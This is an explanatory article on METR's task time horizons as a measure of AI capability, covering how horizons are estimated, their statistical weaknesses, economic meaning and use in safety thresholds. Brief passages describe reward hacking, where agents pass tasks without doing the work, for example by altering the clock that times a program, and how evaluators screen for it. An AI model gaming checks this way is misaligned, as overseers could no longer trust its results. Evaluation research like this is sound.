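# Task time horizons as a measure of AI capability, and their relation to economic value and policy thresholds

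## Background: test scores, task length and thresholds

A task time horizon measures an AI system's capability by the length of the tasks that researchers expect it to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time skilled people need to complete it. If an AI system completes about half of the programming tasks that take programmers about an hour, its 50% time horizon is about an hour.

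METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed the measure in March 2025 and publishes a chart of the results that is read well outside the research community. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), technology optimists cite the chart as a sign that machines with general human ability are close, and people worried about AI safety cite it as a sign of coming catastrophe. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, Fox suggests that an official with time to follow only one indicator of AI progress should arguably follow this one.

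An official who took that advice would still have to work out what the number implies. Time horizons come from tests on software tasks, but governments and company boards have to make decisions about risks, jobs and money. Connecting the two takes several steps, starting with understanding how researchers test AI systems.

### Agents, benchmarks and saturation

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program by itself. An AI agent is a language model combined with software, called a scaffold, that lets it use tools and take many steps toward a goal. In a typical run, the model writes an action, such as a command to search a folder. The scaffold carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses its next action. This repeats until the agent submits its work or reaches its limit on time or text.

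Any test of an agent therefore tests both the model and its scaffold. When METR moved its tests to a different software framework, it compared five models under both frameworks. Two scored significantly higher under the old one, apparently because its scaffold helped them perform slightly better (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

A benchmark is a fixed list of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a benchmark score is the share that a system gets right. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, says that models usually do very poorly on a benchmark at first. As developers improve the models, scores climb until they reach 100%, or stop a little short because some of the questions or official answers are wrong. The benchmark is then saturated, which means that the best systems score too high for it to distinguish between them.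 Two models that both score 98% may still differ a good deal in ability.

The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. After models had nearly mastered it, its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, helped write a harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam, which appeared in early 2025. Models can quickly master harder tests too. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles.

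A new test makes it possible to rank the best systems again, but its scores cannot be compared with earlier ones because different tests have no common unit. Humanity's Last Exam is plainly harder than MMLU, but as Understanding AI points out, it is difficult to say how much harder, so ten points gained on one cannot be compared with ten points gained on the other. Researchers who wanted to describe progress over many years had to rely on their own judgment of how much harder the tests of 2025 were than those of 2017. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) also objected that many benchmarks consist of artificial puzzles that nobody would pay to have solved, and that test authors often select questions that current models get wrong, which biases any comparison with people.

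### METR's proposal

Kwa and colleagues wrote their paper at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research). METR (2025) divides its work into capabilities, risk assessment and the monitoring of AI behavior, all intended to inform how companies manage risk and how governments track it. It also assesses individual companies. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, is about how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

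The proposal was to place tasks of every difficulty on one scale, the time a person needs, so that a multiple-choice question can be compared with a day of engineering, and the questions in an old benchmark with those in a new one. For the first version, Kwa and colleagues assembled a task suite, a fixed collection of 170 tasks for testing agents, from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out the shell script among four files by their names. Finding a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute. In a nine-minute task, the agent has to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. In a task of about an hour, it has to infer the rules for converting one data format to another from examples and write a program that applies them. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a program for testing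 trading strategies run many times faster without losing any of its functions.

The times come from human baselines, which are the measured times and results of skilled people attempting the same tasks under similar conditions. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. Rein explains in the AXRP interview that timing random people would lose the link between the measure and real working life, because those people would never do such work in practice. METR uses estimates for tasks that have no reliable baseline.

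These professionals know their field but not the particular project. Someone who has maintained a piece of software for years can often repair it much faster than an equally able stranger. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours.

METR then runs each agent on the tasks several times. Agents mostly succeed at the short tasks and mostly fail at the long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which an agent's predicted success rate is 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter because agents reach that success rate only on easier tasks. These rates are averages over different tasks, so an agent may complete some tasks near its 50% horizon on every attempt and others on none.

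METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. By then, leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report in The Information relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

Time horizons can saturate too, because a task suite has a limited range of difficulty even though a scale in hours has no upper limit. If an agent completes nearly every task in the suite, the results can't show where its success would drop to half. METR acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* that even its enlarged suite contained relatively few tasks that defeated the newest models. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue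 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Unlike a test score, a time horizon keeps the same unit when METR adds harder tasks.

### What a time horizon does not mean

An article in MIT Technology Review called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". According to the journalist Derek Thompson, METR researcher Sydney Von Arx told the magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph". Much of the misunderstanding comes from stating the result in hours, which readers can easily interpret in their own way.

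The horizon measures task length by how long skilled people take, though many mistake it for the time an agent can run by itself. If a programming task takes skilled people two hours and an agent hands in a working program after fifteen minutes, the agent has completed a two-hour task. An agent that runs all night and produces nothing usable has not completed a task. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would work by trial and error, and partly because they have less to look up. A note published by METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labor (work in which one step follows from another) that an agent can replace at a 50% success rate.

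Many short tasks do not add up to a long one. If an agent solves a thousand mathematics problems that would each take a person an hour, METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide up the problems and finish in an hour. The same applies to finding one sentence in an enormous amount of text. METR's example of a long task is repairing a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what came before. An agent can therefore do a huge amount of work and still have a short time horizon.

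The third misreading, which has the largest practical consequences, is that an eight-hour horizon proves AI can take over eight-hour workdays. Suppose a programmer has looked after a company's payment system for three years. In the morning she asks a colleague which of two customer complaints is urgent. She leaves an odd-looking piece of code alone because she remembers that it is there to meet one bank's rule, fixes the fault elsewhere, and spends the afternoon agreeing with another team on when to install the new version. Only the fix closely resembles the tasks in METR's suite. METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. The hours are measured for a person without such background knowledge. The tasks come mainly from a few technical fields, and horizons in other fields can be very different. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and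 working toward results that no program can score.

An agent with a 50% time horizon of eight hours fails about half of the eight-hour tasks it attempts, and someone has to check which ones failed. METR adds that even tasks shorter than an agent's horizon are not necessarily safe to hand over, since some work is worth automating only if the agent almost never fails.

### Tasks, jobs and economic output

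In these tests, a task is a bounded piece of work with a starting point and a criterion for success. A job contains many tasks, plus the work of deciding which ones need doing, coordinating them with other people's work, and answering for the result. The writer Benjamin Todd illustrates the difference with installing a shelf. Screwing the shelf to the wall most resembles a test task, but somebody also has to decide where it should go, choose a design that suits the room, find a contractor, agree on a price and check that the shelf is up properly.

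Epoch AI, a research organization, combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. One employer's tasks are a small sample, but the result shows that the highest test scores do not guarantee acceptable work.

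Economic output, the value of the goods and services that a firm or country produces, depends on much more than how fast any one task gets done. Suppose an agent cuts the time needed to write a software feature from a day to an hour, but each feature then waits two weeks for a security review. The firm will release few extra features until it speeds up the reviews. The gain also depends on whether customers want the extra features and on what the programmers do with the time they save. Agents could therefore become much better at tasks for some time with little change in employment or national income. But a modest improvement at the slowest step of a process could increase output a great deal.

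### Capability thresholds

A good measure of AI capability would help answer questions about both economics and safety. Safety was the main concern for Kwa and colleagues, who open their paper with the possibility that sufficiently capable systems could develop weapons of mass destruction or copy themselves and adapt outside human control. They note that many leading developers have committed to using measures of specific capabilities to decide which safeguards their systems need.

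Such commitments usually rest on a capability threshold, a stated level of AI ability at which a company or government commits to, or requires, further safeguards. For example, a developer might promise to guard a model's files more strictly and restrict who may use it once the model can break into a well-defended computer network without help.

The case for thresholds is that strict security and slow, careful release are expensive, and many models pose too little danger to justify them. But waiting until a model has done serious harm is worse than applying these safeguards to every model. A threshold requires them only when a model has the abilities that make them necessary. It also lets a company or legislature settle the rule before there is pressure to release a finished product to impatient customers, and it gives outsiders something definite to check.

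All of this requires someone to be able to tell when a system has reached the stated level, and preferably when it is about to, since safeguards take time to build. A saturated benchmark does not help with either. Time horizons look more promising because they are measured in the same unit from year to year, so forecasters can extend the trend. Fox advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the latest value.

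However, a threshold usually concerns a real-world effect, such as a successful attack or a large speedup of research, whereas a time horizon measures performance on a particular set of tasks. METR acknowledges this gap in the case of research. Converting a horizon into a speedup would require measuring how long people spend instructing the agent, waiting for it, checking its output and doing the remaining work themselves, and the test measures none of these.

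Basing a decision on a time horizon requires three inferences. The first is from test results to real work. An agent that succeeds on tidy, self-contained tasks must also succeed when goals are unclear, information is missing and other people are involved. The second is from work to economic value. The value of a finished task is what remains after subtracting the cost of running the agent, checking its output and repairing its failures, and bottlenecks in firms and economies can limit the gains from single tasks. The third is from value, or danger, to a decision. Somebody has to decide how much value or danger justifies a safeguard, a regulation or an investment, and show that the measurement can detect when that level has been reached.

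## How a time horizon is estimated

All three inferences start from the horizon, so any error in it affects their conclusions. METR calculates a horizon by fitting a curve that describes how an agent's success rate falls as tasks take humans longer.

### Choosing and timing the tasks

The March 2025 suite combines three collections. The largest is HCAST, from which Kwa and colleagues took 97 software tasks of between one minute and thirty hours. They added RE-Bench, seven machine learning research problems that each count as eight hours, and wrote 66 new tasks of one to thirty seconds to also measure models from before 2023. A program scores every attempt. Some scores fall on a continuous scale, such as how much faster a piece of software runs, and for these METR sets a pass mark at the level of human performance. On RE-Bench, the pass mark is people's average score after seven to nine hours.

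Many tasks are similar to one another, and an agent that can do one can often do the rest. METR groups such tasks into families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of sixteen tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

Kwa and colleagues timed the tasks using more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the very short tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR generally sets a task's length from the successful attempts alone. Researchers estimated the time for 21 HCAST tasks that had no human baseline.

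When several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If three people need one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is about two and a half hours, while the ordinary average is three hours and forty minutes. The geometric mean suits working times because people's speeds tend to differ by multiples, and because one very slow worker raises it less.

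### Running the agent

METR first tries a new model on a small development set of tasks, which its staff use to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures, such as when a model can do the work but formats its commands wrongly. They then test the model on a larger set. METR says it launches six independent runs for each task, while Kwa and colleagues used about eight. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but equipment failures, broken tasks and checking usually extend the process to at least one or two weeks.

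Repeated runs are useful because a model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. But runs on the same task often have the same result, so a seventh run on an old task adds much less information than a first run on a new one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models, with all runs having the same result in 83% of model-task pairs. If runs were independent draws at the success rate that METR's type of curve predicts, the figure would be about 60%.

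Some runs pass without the agent having done the work, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent that has to speed up a program might alter the clock that measures its speed. METR searches for reward hacking with language models, keyword searches and manual reading. Several human reviewers then examine the suspicious runs and decide which to score again. METR also checks whether the agent had a large enough token budget, since a failure caused by running out partway through is weak evidence about the agent's ability.

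### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time for every task and a set of passes and failures for the agent. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for probabilities:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *p* is the predicted probability of success, *t* is the task's human time and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the difference between the logarithms is zero and *p* is one half. The logarithms have base 2, so a difference of one means one time is double the other. The slope, β, sets how quickly the probability of success falls with each doubling of *t*. The fitting program finds the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

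Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6. The odds of failure, meaning the probability of failure divided by the probability of success, are 1 at four hours. Each doubling of task length multiplies these odds by exp(0.6), or about 1.8. The predicted success rate is therefore 35% on eight-hour tasks and 23% on sixteen-hour tasks. It is 65% on two-hour tasks and 77% on one-hour tasks.

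The 80% horizon follows from the same curve. An 80% success rate means odds of success of 4 to 1, and reaching them from even odds takes ln 4 / 0.6, or about 2.3, halvings of the task length. That divides the length by about five, so the agent's 80% horizon is about 48 minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is *h* × 2^(−1.386/β), which is about 38% of the 50% horizon when β is 1 and about 4% when β is 0.3.

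GPT-5 is close to the example. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (reported in tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts). The 50% horizon is about five and a half times the 80% horizon, which implies a β of about 0.56. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete roughly a quarter of eight-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

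METR calculates a 95% confidence interval for each horizon by bootstrapping. It draws task families at random from the suite, with some appearing more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks, and fits the curve again. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. The interval describes how much the horizon might change if METR had chosen other tasks of the same kind. It does not account for uncertainty in the human times, because every repetition treats them as exact.

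### Three versions of the suite

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. It doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days) between GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of two seconds, and the models of early 2025. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. They also tried linear and hyperbolic curves, which fitted the data much worse.

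In January 2026, METR replaced the original suite, TH1.0, with TH1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Many of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, had faulty scoring or made reward hacking easy. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives five of the new estimates in minutes, with 95% intervals. METR calculated these figures before a correction in March 2026.

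| Model | 50% horizon on TH1.0 | 50% horizon on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5 had not changed, but its estimated horizon rose by 55%, mostly because of the new mix of tasks and chance variation between runs. The new estimates generally fell within the old intervals. One exception was a later version of GPT-4, which dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. The additional long tasks narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, although its upper end was still more than twice the central estimate.

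The improvement did not last long. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the number literally, because the suite was nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

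The third version, TH2, came out with Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update, whose title describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure". GPT-6 Astra was among the models that had reached a time horizon of about a working week, according to Faisal, though models still fell short of people on work that requires judgment. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

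The 3.6-month doubling time, about 110 days, is about half the original seven months, but most of the difference had appeared before TH2. The long-run average includes several years of slower growth. Using only models released since 2023, METR found a doubling time of 165 days on TH1.0 and 131 days on TH1.1. Using only models released since 2024, it found 109 and 89 days. The 3.6-month figure is within the range of these estimates.

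Cotra's own forecast illustrates how much the acceleration mattered. In January 2026 she calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Her central estimate was 24 hours, to allow for faster growth, and she gave a one in five chance that the horizon would exceed about 40 hours. By November, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about a working week, or 40 hours, near the top of her range, though on a different suite from the one she had in mind.

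### What moves the number

Much of the uncertainty comes from having few long tasks. In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry concluded that the selection of tasks affected the results more than any of the analysis choices he examined. The suite's roughly 230 tasks take from one second to more than 20 hours, with none longer than 30 hours, and a handful of tasks can determine the result near the top of that range. When Barry left out the tasks that METR has made public, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the fall came from removing the RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and Barry thought the high scores were legitimate, since the model is generally strong at optimization problems. Its estimated horizon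 would therefore rise or fall with the number of such tasks in the suite.

The human times are least reliable for the same long tasks. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in the whole suite have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Barry calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could therefore be a two-hour task.

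Errors in the tasks' listed human times can bias the horizon. Tasks rank among the longest partly because they are long and partly because someone overestimated them, so their listed times are probably too high on average. This lengthens the 50% horizons of the strongest models, which depend most on those tasks. Barry tried to remove the effect by adding more noise to the human times, observing how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this suggested a 50% horizon 25 to 40% shorter. He warned against taking the figure too seriously, since the same amount of added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. When he capped every task at eight hours, recent models' horizons fell by 10 to 15%.

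Reliable human times will be harder to get as task suites include longer tasks. METR usually obtains about four attempts per task. At that rate, timing people on sixteen 40-hour tasks would take about as many hours as all the human attempts in the original paper.

Leaving out failed human attempts, by contrast, lowers the estimated horizon. If two people finish a task in three hours and two others give up after six, METR's method gives the task a length of three hours, even though the failed attempts show that it can take more than six. Nearly half the attempts on the longer task collections failed, so the method leaves out much of the evidence. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an analysis of METR's data from late November, found that taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28 to 47%.

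Agents' passes can also be scored wrongly. Suppose a model appears to have a horizon of eight hours, but one in five of its successes at that length turns out to be reward hacking. Its real success rate on eight-hour tasks is then 40%, and with a β of 0.6, its corrected horizon is about five hours. The estimate will be too long if a review misses some of the cheating, and too short if it rejects unusual but honest solutions. These errors have the greatest effect when a suite has few tasks, because each task then has more weight.

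An error in METR's own analysis had a smaller effect. Until March 3, 2026, the fitting program included a penalty on steep slopes (regularization), which made every curve a little flatter than the data warranted. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons.

Even without the penalty, the logistic curve can be too flat. It predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but models sometimes do. These failures count heavily against the fit, so the program produces a gentler slope, which fits the easy tasks better but lengthens the 50% horizon. Barry demonstrated this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

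He also tried about ten other ways to fit the data, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular shape. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on task families held out of the fit used one slope for all models. When he combined several of these curves with his correction for noisy human times, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was roughly seven to eight hours on the full suite and a little over five hours on the private tasks alone. Most of these results fall within METR's published interval, near the bottom.

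*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler (2026)* compares two curves on the mathematical programming problems of the website Project Euler. One is METR's curve, and the other has success decaying exponentially with the time a human needs. The two curves ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude, though the exact number of hours depended on the curve.

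### Whether difficulty rises evenly with time

METR assumes in all its statistical models that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. They gave each task a difficulty based on which of the 26 AI models solved it, and used a flexible curve to describe how difficulty rises with human time. They also allowed for similarities between tasks in the same family and for the tendency of repeated runs to agree.

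Over most of the range, difficulty rose steadily with task length, close to the straight line that METR assumes. But between about two and 30 minutes it was nearly flat, and tasks that take people 20 minutes were only slightly harder for the models than tasks that take three. A small improvement in a model can therefore make its horizon jump across this range. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

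The reanalysis's curves predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's method did on all 12 measures used, though most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new horizons for those models lay outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were nearly the same, so the reanalysis barely changes the estimates for 2026.

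However, it raises a doubt about the longer tasks in TH2, because difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again between, say, two days and a week, a small improvement in capability would produce several rapid doublings of the time horizon. If it rises steeply instead, real progress would barely change the horizon. METR's logistic curve could not reveal either pattern because it assumes a straight line.

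### The trend and the level

These problems affect the horizon estimated for a particular model more than they affect the trend, because many of them shift all models in the same direction. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. Kwa and colleagues similarly argue that a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises the horizons of all models together, so they are more confident in the trend than in any single horizon.

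ErnestScribbler's analysis supports this. ErnestScribbler replaced METR's fixed human times with ranges that reflected the differences between people, the small number of attempts, and the lack of any successful attempt on some tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons' confidence intervals became 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, so a reported horizon of 40 hours could mean anything from about 17 to 92 hours.

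*BRIDGE (2026)* uses a different method and also finds exponential growth, with a doubling time of about six months. It infers how hard tasks are from models' results and converts that difficulty into human time, which avoids having to time people on each new task. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They point out that METR estimates horizons without using release dates, so the regular growth cannot be a product of the fitting. They also calculated an ability score for each model from its pattern of successes, without converting the score into hours. After rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore track the models' general ability on these tasks well even where the hours on its axis are misleading.

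Changing the tasks has a larger effect than varying the human times, which produced only small changes in ErnestScribbler's analysis. The move from TH1.0 to TH1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, because the new tasks lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The two suites also don't confirm the trend independently, because they share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents (2026)*.

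An error in the human times can also change the trend if it grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned its more skilled people to its harder tasks, though this is unclear from the public data. If so, the listed times for those tasks and the newest models' horizons would be too short, and true growth would be faster than it appears. Kwa and colleagues may have met a similar problem on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real open-source software, where they found that the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own suite. The SWE-bench Verified task times represent people who already know the software, and may understate how long outsiders would need, especially on the easier tasks.

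There is strong evidence that time horizons on tasks of this kind have grown exponentially and have recently doubled every three to five months. The evidence is much weaker for any specific doubling time within that range, or for treating a model with a 12-hour horizon as distinct from one with an eight-hour horizon.

Whether uncertainty about the horizon or about its growth rate matters more depends on the decision. Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 hours, about two doublings from a working week. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is correct, leading models would reach a one-month horizon in about seven more months at the recent rate, or about 14 at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. Both dates come before mid-2028, the earliest date that Kwa and colleagues obtained by extending their original trend. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon, or 1.2 doublings, would move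 the first date by a little over four months. The growth rate therefore matters far more than the starting point for a forecast several years ahead. For a rule that takes effect when a model reaches 40 hours, the level matters, because an error of that size could cause the rule to cover a model it shouldn't or miss one it should.

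## What task length adds to benchmark scores, and what it misses

METR paid for more than 2,500 hours of human work to time its first suite of tasks, and the resulting horizons are still uncertain by a factor of two or more. Percentage scores cost far less, and researchers can combine them into a single number without timing anyone. Time horizons are worth the extra cost only if measuring in hours allows comparisons that cheaper measures don't, and if the time people need for a task is a good guide to how hard it is for AI.

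### Percentages, an index and hours

A percentage score is the simplest measure because it doesn't require fitting a curve. But it is meaningful only relative to one test, and according to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around saturation by linking tests. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks and infers how hard each one is from models that have taken several of them. Suppose model A scores 30% and model B scores 70% on an old test, while B scores 30% and model C scores 70% on a new one. A and C have no test in common, but each can be compared with B. The new test is harder, because B scores lower on it. If both tests separate models equally sharply, C is as far ahead of B as B is ahead of A.

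Ho and colleagues describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It resembles item response theory, which test designers use to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The fitting program estimates all these values together from the table of scores. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end reveal little about its capability.

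A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with ECI. WeirdML, which tests machine learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and one with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

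The size of a point is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to those two.

A time horizon comes from the same kind of curve, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of *C* and the logarithm of human time in place of *D*. The main difference is that Epoch AI infers difficulty from the models' own scores, while METR times people doing the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian call METR's approach "capability anchoring" because it ties an abstract ability score to something outside the test. They cite the Lexile Framework for reading as an older example from education.

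### What hours add

Hours are easier to understand than index points. Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that absolute ECI values are "meaningless by themselves" and useful only for comparing models. It also publishes a chart that converts an ECI value into expected scores on each benchmark, but this mainly helps people who know the benchmarks. GPT-5's time horizon of a little over two hours gives a manager who has never heard of those benchmarks a rough idea of the size of job the model can handle.

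A scale in hours also covers a very wide range of ability. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, and GPT-6 Astra's is about 40 hours, 72,000 times as long. No single test scored as a percentage could compare the two, because any test easy enough for GPT-2 to get some answers right would be trivial for GPT-6 Astra. The ECI can also compare models this far apart, but only through a chain of tests and models in between. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so new results can slightly change the scores of old models.

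The clearest advantage of measuring in hours is in forecasting. Researchers can time people on a task before any model can do it, so a forecaster can describe in advance what a future horizon would mean. For example, a horizon of 167 hours would mean that a model completes about half of the month-long tasks in a suite like METR's. For the ECI, Epoch AI can't estimate a benchmark's difficulty until models have attempted it. A forecaster could correctly predict that the index will gain 20 points in two years without knowing what work models will then be able to do.

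Even so, the meaning of a very long horizon is unclear. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa points out that every task in the suite is self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. He says there is no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or only with a manager's regular feedback. It is also uncertain how fast horizons would grow at that range. A system able to do anything people can do would arguably have an infinite horizon, so growth would eventually have to become faster than exponential. Kwa notes that in one well-known forecasting model, different assumptions about that speedup move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

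The ECI's strengths are its breadth and low cost. It can use any benchmark scored between 0 and 1, including tests in fields where nobody has timed people. However, it can give a low score to a model that excels in one specialty, and if developers inflate benchmark scores by optimizing for popular benchmarks, the ECI will be inflated too.

### Whether human time predicts difficulty

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This is generally true of METR's software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (Kwa and Cheng, July 2025) examines other fields, using nine benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some information about how long the tasks take people. It fits METR's curve to the scores, adjusting for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

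When a benchmark reported scores for individual tasks, or for groups of easy and hard tasks, Kwa and Cheng estimated both the horizon and the slope, β, which measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. They excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half of the models had a β below 0.25. At that value, doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by only 28%, and a gain of about six percentage points near the middle of the curve doubles the horizon. When β is 0.6, doubling the horizon takes a gain of about 15 points.

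Other benchmarks reported only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both the time horizon and the slope, β. For these, Kwa and Cheng assumed a β of 0.6, the average on METR's own suite. On METR's tasks, this shortcut gave horizons that were always within a factor of two of the original estimates and usually within 25%. But it exaggerated the growth in horizons on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems with a much steeper slope.

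| Field | 50% horizon in mid-2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and programming | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Calculated by a separate method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Length barely predicts success | None |

The similar results in mathematics and science suggest that METR's original numbers were not specific to its task suite. Computer use, which includes tasks such as changing a setting by looking at the screen and clicking, was about two years behind. Part of the reason may have been inaccurate clicking, since an agent that misses a button fails even a one-minute task, however well it reasons. OSWorld, the paper that introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse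 clicks.

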